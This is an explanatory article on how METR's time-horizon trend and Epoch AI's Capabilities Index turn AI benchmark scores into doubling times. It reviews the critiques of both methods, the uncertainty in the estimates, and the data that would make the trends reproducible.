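# Can a single exponential fit through public AI capability scores be trusted, and what data would make it reproducible?

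## What a capability trend line shows and what it claims

A capability trend line is a line through the test scores of AI models, plotted against their release dates. If the vertical axis is logarithmic and the points lie close to a straight line, readers usually take one number from the chart, the doubling time, which is how long the measured quantity takes to double. Two trend lines have become standard references. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, charts the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

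A capability trend line is built from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a task suite is the specific collection and version of tasks behind a score. METR's first suite had 170 tasks. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Another is to write custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading simulator, which takes about eight hours.

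A language model needs a harness, or scaffold, to attempt work of that second kind. The harness is the software that provides the prompts, tools and memory handling and sets the limits during a test. Each point on a chart therefore shows the combined score of a model and its harness. Most trend lines include only frontier models, meaning those that set a new best score when they came out.

A single benchmark is poorly suited to a long-term trend line. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning models solve so much of the test that it no longer distinguishes between them. A percentage score also cannot double once it has passed 50. Both METR and Epoch AI therefore convert scores into another quantity before drawing a trend line.

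### From a straight line to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity starts at $y_0$ and doubles every $T$ days. After $t$ days it is

$$y(t) = y_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log_2 y(t) = \log_2 y_0 + \frac{t}{T}.$$

The second form is a straight line in $t$ with slope $1/T$. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms and inverting its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's chart, and got a doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about a third of one per cent a day.

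A quantity that doubles every $T$ days grows by a factor of $2^{365/T}$ in a year. METR (2026) revised its estimates in January and gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit reaches. The fit over the longest period has a doubling time of 196.5 days, which is 1.86 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.6.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) | Doublings a year | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
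|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 | 1.86 | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 | 2.79 | 7 times | 48 times |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 | 4.12 | 17 times | 300 times |

The doubling time is in the exponent, so modest differences in it compound quickly. The longest of these doubling times is 2.2 times the shortest, but after two years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 23. Sampling error compounds in the same way. METR's 95% interval for the fit from 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to growth of about 5 to 11 times a year. The choice of starting date is a curve-fitting question that this arithmetic can't resolve.

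If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the whole trend line shifts upwards but its slope stays the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues could argue that their forecast of agents doing days or weeks of work within a decade would survive a tenfold error in the absolute measurements. An error that grows with time does change the slope. If true growth is threefold a year and the tests overstate capability by a further 20% each year, the chart will show growth of 3.6 times a year and a doubling time of just under 200 days, when the true one is 230.

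### The two lines and the people who use them

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published on 19 March 2025, introduced METR's trend line. Its vertical axis is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of two seconds and o3, from 2025, has one of about 110 minutes, with a doubling roughly every seven months in between. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the time an AI spends on it, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

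METR keeps adding models, and they have become too capable for its task suite to measure well. Its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

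The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI publishes the code. A model rates higher for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder when capable models do badly on it. The method is related to item response theory, which examiners use to estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

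Strictly speaking, the ECI line is not an exponential at all. It is straight on an ordinary axis, at so many points a year, and the index has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that a score has doubled. The link to doubling runs through METR's data. The paper behind the index, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found frontier models gaining 0.55 units a year on its original scale, and found that one unit goes with a rise of 3.69 in the natural logarithm of the time horizon. Multiply the two and horizons grow by $e^{2.03}$, or 7.6 times a year, a doubling in 4.1 months. (The paper's main text has "around 5 months" and its footnote about 4.)

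The METR chart has the wider audience. An April 2026 feature in the Indian Express described AI researchers and Wall Street investors searching it for signs of a slowdown or an acceleration. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that it is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Forecasters use it too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

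*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, uses the ECI as its main measure. AI companies also run private versions of the index. OpenAI's version shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's own shows 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version adds many internal benchmarks, and according to the notes page *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

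In November 2026, a slope of this kind mattered for a company's safety policy. METR had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on the company's own index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

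### Three claims on one line

People use the same trend line to make three different claims. The weakest is that scores on these tests rose in this pattern. A stronger claim is that the underlying ability grew at this rate, and the strongest is that it will keep growing at that rate. Each stronger claim needs all the evidence for the one before it, plus more.

Assessing the claim about scores requires only the data points and a fair comparison of curves. METR reports that an exponential fits its 2019–2025 data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. Readers can dispute the starting date, but they don't need to agree on what intelligence is to judge the fit.

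The claim about ability also needs tasks that represent the work people care about and a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, denies that such a scale exists. No known unit of AI capability always stands for the same amount of "better", in the way that one degree Celsius is always the same amount of "hotter". Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but it was the time humans take to do the tasks that had doubled. One of the METR paper's main authors, in a note on its limitations that METR published in January 2026, warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

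The evidence on whether the tasks are representative is mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or scarce resources. Models did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar pace on both halves. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Horizons for visual computer use, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The slope can be correct despite gaps like these, by the argument about constant factors above.

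Data from real work fit the trend line less well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to 79% for monitoring training runs. These results are far below what one would expect from METR's suite. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, both the level and the slope of the line are wrong for this kind of work. However, five months is a short series, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate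 the progress.

The forecast needs a reason to expect the causes of growth to persist, which past scores alone cannot provide. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is five doublings above that, which would take 2.7 years at 196.5 days per doubling or 1.2 years at 88.6. Kwa and colleagues projected a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031 and called the extrapolation naive. Ho and colleagues projected 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and added that their method does not account for what drives the trend. Judging whether the drivers will persist would require evidence about computing power, data and research methods. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none that would slow progress within twelve months, but it expressed no confidence in that finding, and Anthropic redacted the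 analysis.

### What it means to check a line

There are three ways to check a result. A reanalysis repeats the calculation on the same data, perhaps with other assumptions. A re-run gives the same tests to the same models again. A replication with new tasks tests the same claim on different material.

METR's trend line has undergone all of these checks to some extent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the public data, accounting for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons changed much more. METR also re-ran its evaluations when it changed its testing software. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Two of the five models scored significantly better under the old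 software.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Growth was again exponential, but the doubling time, which is the figure most people quote, was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark underestimates how long its easier tasks take.

A trend that passes a reanalysis is reproducible, but it may still be wrong. METR publishes its code and data, so anyone can recompute its line, but they would get the same line even if the tasks were a poor guide to real work. Conversely, the finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed may well be correct, but outsiders cannot recompute it because the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

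A full check of a trend line calls for five kinds of data:

- Benchmark versions and test conditions, because a change in the tasks, the scoring rule or the harness can move a point when the model has stayed the same.
- Run records, the stored result of every attempt by every model at every task, from which others can recompute a score and its uncertainty.
- Held-out test sets, tasks kept away from developers and out of training data, so that a high score reflects ability and not memory.
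- Compute and hardware reports, which help to separate better methods from larger budgets, both in making a model and in running it during the test.
- Independent replications, by people who did not produce the original line and who have enough access to models and internal data to get a different answer.

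## How test scores become a quantity that can double

A percentage score can't keep doubling because it stops at 100%, so METR and Epoch AI have to convert scores into a quantity with no upper limit. The simplest is the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$. A model that solves half its tasks has odds of 1. Doubling the odds four times raises its success rate to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%, and the odds can keep doubling as the rate approaches 100%. Both organisations build on the logarithm of the odds. METR then converts the result into hours of human work, while Epoch AI leaves it on its own scale.

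### From pass rates to a time horizon

For most tasks in METR's suite, skilled professionals were timed doing the work, and an average of the successful times became the task's human time. AI models then attempt each task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. For the machine-learning research problems, which all count as eight hours long, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

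METR next fits a logistic curve to each AI model's results separately. If $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = a - b\log_2 t.$$

Here $a$ is the log-odds of success on a task that takes a human one minute, and $b$ is how much the log-odds drop each time the human time doubles. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero, which is $h = 2^{a/b}$ minutes. Some tasks are near-copies, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

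Take a model with $b = 0.6$ and $a = 3.6$. Its horizon is $2^6$, or 64 minutes. A successor with the same $b$ and $a = 4.2$ has a horizon of $2^7$, or 128 minutes. With this slope, every rise of 0.6 in $a$ doubles the horizon, whether it was two minutes or two days to begin with. In percentages, the same doubling looks much less dramatic:

| Human time of the task | Success rate with a 64-minute horizon | Success rate with a 128-minute horizon |
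|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 92% | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 65% |
| About 4 hours | 23% | 35% |
| About 17 hours | 8% | 14% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Log-odds at 80% are $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so the human time has to halve about 2.3 times ($1.39/0.6$). That makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 13 minutes for the first model and 26 for the second. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of $b$ between about 0.54 and 0.69.

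Because each model's curve has only two parameters, better results on short tasks can lower the model's 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 that changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make it fit much worse. The best fit to the real data is therefore a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length.

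A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until March 2026 the fit included a penalty on steep curves, which flattened all of them slightly. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models much less.

### Does the change of scale create the exponential?

On METR's original suite, o3 scored about 66%, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. Opus 4.5's time horizon, however, is roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. Some critics conclude that converting scores to horizons produces the doubling, because a chart of the raw scores would show a nine-point gain, which would not look explosive. One critic recovered the exponential trend from total scores alone, using the same slope for every model and no information about which tasks each had solved.

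A rough calculation shows why that works. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is about 17 doublings. Suppose they were spread evenly over those doublings, and each AI model solved every task up to some length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon would then add about six points to the raw score. The five-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would mean a horizon 1.8 times as long, and the nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 would mean one 2.8 times as long. Both ratios are close to those in the chart, although this calculation doesn't use a logistic curve.

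The critics are right that the conversion from score to horizon is close to mechanical, but the logistic curve isn't what makes the trend exponential. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, replaced it with a deliberately crude straight-line fit and still got an exponential. The employee attributes the trend to the data, in which tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time, raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate, and AI models consistently do worse on longer tasks.

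The spread of tasks is a design choice, but the steady rise in scores and the link between length and difficulty are findings that could have turned out differently. The line would have gone flat if scores had stalled, and the horizon would not have been a meaningful measure if human time had failed to predict success. METR mentions a similar case, in which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours.

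The choice of curve affects individual points. METR tried eleven other ways of estimating Opus 4.6's success rates, including curves with thicker tails and methods that assume no particular shape. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by about 2, with most alternatives giving a lower 50% horizon than the standard method. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 1.5 equals about eleven weeks of progress. Estimates for most other models varied less, because Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the task suite. When METR tested each method on families of tasks left out of the fit, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted the results best, so estimating a separate $b$ for each model seems to add more noise than information.

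The remaining part of the objection is that the logarithm counts the step from one hour to two as much as the step from one minute to two, which needs a justification. One defence is that complicated work is nested. A software project contains several features, and each feature contains several functions, so an extra layer of complexity multiplies the time instead of adding to it. This is plausible as a description of work in general, but it doesn't establish that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty for an AI. The test results can help to answer that question.

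### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put that question to METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The two Berkeley statisticians replaced the logarithm of human time with a function whose shape they left open:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI $j$, $\beta$ is a slope common to all the AIs, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method in effect assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, and required only that it never slope downwards. METR had also tried splines, but with a separate one for each AI model, and they did no better than the simpler curves. Using a single $f$ for all 26 AIs pools the evidence, and $f$ can then be read as an estimate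 of how hard a task of a given length tends to be.

They also fitted a fuller version using item response theory. Each task has its own difficulty, scattered around $f$, and tasks in the same family share part of their deviation from $f$. The model also allows for correlation between one AI's repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information about an AI than single attempts at eight different tasks.

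A flexible curve will nearly always look better on the data used to fit it, so Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from curves fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, which gave twelve measures. The shared-slope logistic curve beat METR's standard method on eleven of these, and both versions of Nguyen and Fithian's curve beat the shared-slope curve on all twelve.

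The improvement is consistent but not overwhelming. For most individual AIs, the margin of error is too wide to separate the methods, so the evidence comes from the pooled comparison. The improvement also comes mainly from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the competing curves are nearly identical.

The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a logarithmic axis. In their fits, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon also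 have similar success rates on tasks of every length, even though they are nearly two doublings apart on the chart.

How people did the tasks may explain part of this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead varies between tasks and adds to the human time, but it doesn't necessarily make a task harder for an AI.

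If ability rises steadily and difficulty is flat across task lengths of 2 to 30 minutes, the horizon should stay near 2 minutes, jump to about 30 minutes and then continue rising. METR's chart shows no such jump. To see why, Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ themselves, shifted and stretched to fit METR's logarithmic axis. The result almost matched METR's chart, with an $R^2$ of 0.996, and was visibly closer to it than their own recalculated horizons were.

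The algebra explains the match. With a straight-line $f$, the logarithm of the horizon is $\alpha_j/\beta$. With a curved $f$, it is $f^{-1}(\alpha_j/\beta)$, so the conversion from ability to time depends on the shape of $f$. Each AI's ability estimate draws on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it, so forcing a straight line through that stretch barely changes the abilities. But it changes the conversion into minutes enough to push some mid-range horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's chart may therefore be a better picture of ability than of time, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that the plotted quantity shouldn't be called a time horizon where $f$ is not straight.

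Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the observed exponential. None of the fits use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points to follow a trend over time. The best-supported finding is that ability, measured in log-odds, has risen at a roughly steady rate. The claim that the horizon doubles every so many months also depends on converting ability into human time, which is less secure. The conversion looks sound above 30 minutes, where frontier models have been since 2025, but poor for the 2023 and 2024 models in the middle of the long-run trend. The suite has no tasks above 30 hours, and they see no reason why $f$ should stay straight there.

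### Whose hours the horizon counts

Nguyen and Fithian take for granted that the human times are sound and the tasks representative. Both assumptions have drawn criticism.

When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times. For times of 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110. The geometric mean suits data in which people differ by multiples, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts AI performance better. According to METR, using the ordinary average would raise the human times by about 25%. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that have no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded. In the original suite, researchers estimated the times for only 21 of 169 tasks (12%).

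Failed attempts do not count towards the human time. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so nearly half are left out. This tends to make human times too short, because the people who would have needed longest are missing, and it would make AI horizons too short as well. Kwa and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that many failures had nothing to do with difficulty. For instance, the pay scheme gave people a reason to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task that suited them better. When people are scored in the same way as the AI models, their 50% horizon is about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that horizon artificially low.

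The people timed were also new to the work. METR gave some real repairs from its own code repository to outside contractors and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon is therefore best read as an hour of work by a competent newcomer, which might be only a few minutes for someone who knows the code.

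Nathan Witkin argues in his essay for Transformer that these human times are too unreliable to support any conclusion. METR recruited participants mostly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that about three people completed each task. Participants earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work paid more. METR also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, and Witkin thinks the average participant still gained by taking longer. He considers the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times near-proof that the human times are inflated.

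In the later part of the Transformer essay, Witkin argues that the error in the human times probably isn't constant. He is answering the usual reply that a constant error would shift the line without changing its slope. A three-second task takes everyone about three seconds, but a task that took a generalist ten hours might take a specialist two. Better baselines would then shorten the times mainly for long tasks, which would lengthen the doubling time. He adds that METR's published intervals treat the human times as exact. When readers of Transformer objected that the graph must contain some information, he replied that it shouldn't change anyone's beliefs, except by showing that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he thinks nobody doubts.

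METR did not comment before the essay appeared. Its note on the limitations of time horizons, from the same month, doesn't mention Witkin but discusses many of the same issues. In the note, METR concedes that top engineers would be faster than the participants and that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but holds that consistency matters more than any particular convention. METR also argues that even an error that grows with task length would not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length.

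To put numbers on that last argument, suppose the shortest tasks have the right human times, the longest are ten times too long, and the error grows evenly in between. A 10,000-fold range is 13.3 doublings, and a tenfold error removes 3.3 of them. The doubling time would rise by a third, from 207 days to 276, but the growth would still be exponential. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty in the human times mattered even less. METR therefore has the stronger argument on the long-run trend, and "zero" is too harsh.

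The same kind of error distorts the doubling time far more over a short period. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16, but the 16-hour tasks really take 4. Horizons have then doubled twice rather than four times, so the true doubling time is twice the measured one. METR acknowledges in its note that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a systematic error in estimating their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

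There is some evidence that the recorded times for long tasks are inflated. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the best estimate of a task's length. Where experts had estimated the length before anyone was timed, 80% of their estimates fell within a factor of 4. With this much noise, the tasks with the longest recorded times will tend to be those with the largest overestimates. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise in simulations, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 25% to 40% with the current type of curve, though the method is shaky and METR would not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so a correction of this kind would flatten the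 recent part of the line and leave the older part almost unchanged.

The quarrel over realism is partly a quarrel over human time as a measure of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work:

- A program scores the result automatically.
- No other people or AI agents are involved.
- Resources are seldom scarce.
- A single mistake is rarely fatal.
- The surroundings stay still unless the AI changes them.

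On the messier half of the tasks that take a minute or more, no AI model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The paper also reports that models improved at a comparable rate on the messier half, which is a reasonable defense of the slope but doesn't justify reading the vertical axis as a measure of what AI can do in an office. METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, which seems about right. METR also acknowledges that companies can train their models on any task that a program can grade, so a test made of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own.

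### An index with no hours attached

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the trouble with human times by not using them. Its model predicts the score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(k_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the AI model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $k_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce a large table of published scores. The table has many gaps because no model has a score on every benchmark, but the method works as long as the benchmarks have models in common. If GPT-4 and a much later model share no benchmark, models with scores on both the older and the newer benchmarks link them.

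Only the difference $C_m - D_b$ enters the formula, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every $k_b$ also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore don't determine the scale's zero or unit, and the two anchor scores, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, set both. With anchors of 30 and 50, the index would fit the scores equally well, but GPT-5's score would be 67% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's instead of 15%.

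In the model, a five-point ECI gain on any one benchmark multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting score. A straight ECI line over time therefore means that the odds grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on the benchmark.

Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off between the two approaches. METR ties ability to an outside scale that everyone understands, so it needs to know how long each task takes a human. The ECI has no such scale, which lets it combine many different benchmarks but makes its points harder to interpret. The two approaches are still closely related, since on METR's own data, Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores, which have no natural unit, rise along the same line as the time horizon does on a logarithmic axis.

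Written as an equation, the link that Ho and colleagues found between capability scores and horizons is

$$\log_2 h = c + qC,$$

and a steady rise in $C$ produces exponential growth in $h$. Suppose the index gains 14 points a year while horizons double every four months. That is three doublings a year, or one for every 4.7 points, and the two charts describe the same progress. Choosing the horizon chart makes it look explosive and choosing the ECI chart makes it look steady, but neither look is evidence about the pace.

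The equation is an empirical regularity and has been shown to hold only over the range where it has been checked. If the relation between human time and difficulty changes for tasks longer than those in METR's suite, $q$ will change too, and a straight ECI line will no longer imply a constant doubling time.

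## How uncertain each point is, and what run records reveal

Each dot on METR's chart is based on about a thousand attempts, or runs, by one AI model at the tasks in the suite. The data form a table with one row per run. The rows below are invented, but the columns are the ones Nguyen and Fithian list for METR's data.

| Model | Task | Run | Success | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Repair a web server | 1 | 1 | 45 minutes |
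| Model A | Repair a web server | 2 | 1 | 45 minutes |
| Model A | Repair a web server | 3 | 1 | 45 minutes |
| Model A | Train a classifier | 1 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Model A | Train a classifier | 2 | 0 | 4 hours |
| Model A | Train a classifier | 3 | 1 | 4 hours |

METR fits its logistic curve to the last two columns. To weight the tasks as METR does, a reader also needs to know which tasks belong to the same family.

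Rows like these contain much more information than a total score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other organisations' benchmarks, some of which publish only one overall score per model. A single score can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve, so METR uses the average slope from its own suite. The resulting horizon can be badly wrong if it is far from the benchmark's median task length. For this reason, METR asks other researchers to publish results for each task.

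METR's public data and code cover both the original suite and the version that replaced it in January 2026, but METR keeps most of the tasks themselves private, to protect the test. Instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks:

- 1 of the 66 very short tasks.
- 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.
- All 5 tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

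The five columns above also give only the final result of each run, so a zero could mean that the model gave a wrong answer, ran out of budget or broke the rules.

The run records can settle questions that written descriptions leave open. For example, METR's chart page describes six runs per task, while Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR on modelling assumptions gives eight as typical. Counting the rows in the records gives the actual number of runs for any model.

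### Why six runs are worth less than six

Many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, so runs would all agree about 60% of the time even if they were independent. For example, a model with a 99% chance of success on a task will pass all eight runs 92% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that runs all agreed 83% of the time.

The dependence between runs of the same task is much more obvious for tasks near a model's horizon. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If each run were an independent coin toss, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

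Some tasks are harder for every AI than their length suggests, and some contain an obstacle that only certain models can overcome. A model faces the same obstacle each time it repeats the task.

Let $r$ be the correlation between two runs by the same model at the same task, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one run. The average of $n$ runs has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

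The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent runs that would give the same precision. With six runs and an illustrative $r$ of 0.6, the denominator is 4, so the six runs are worth 1.5 independent ones. The margin of error is twice what it would be if the runs were independent. More runs of the same task hardly help, because even a hundred would be worth only 1.66 independent ones. Running two different tasks once each would give more information.

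GPT-5's results suggest that a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task is realistic for tasks near the horizon. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of those tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, its chance of success has a variance of 1/6 across tasks. The outcome of a single run has a total variance of 1/4. The correlation is the ratio of the two, or about 0.67.

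Nguyen and Fithian point out that the dependence makes the fitted curve less certain than you would expect from the number of rows, but not necessarily wrong.

### Resampling by task family

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the existing one. For each AI model, the steps are:

1. Draw task families at random from the list of about 80, with replacement, so that some families appear more than once and others not at all.
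2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and then runs within each chosen task.
3. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
4. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

Drawing whole families keeps related results together. The largest families have 20 tasks with six runs each, so a model that happens to be good at one of these families could collect 120 successes. A bootstrap that drew rows one at a time would count these as 120 independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be much too narrow.

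The interval shows how far the horizon might move if METR used a different set of tasks of the same kind. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The interval doesn't cover mistakes in the human times or the scoring.

Overlap between intervals is also a poor guide to whether two results differ when both come from the same tasks. When METR changed its testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks fell from 9.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.1) to 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4). The intervals overlap heavily, but METR then compared the success rates task by task, which removes the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks, and found that GPT-4o had done significantly better under the old software. That comparison requires results for each task, which can't be recovered from the two horizons and their intervals.

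### Few tasks at the top

The table gives METR's January estimates for four models and the March estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
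| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

For three years, the intervals stayed about the same width relative to their estimates, and then they roughly tripled. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling.

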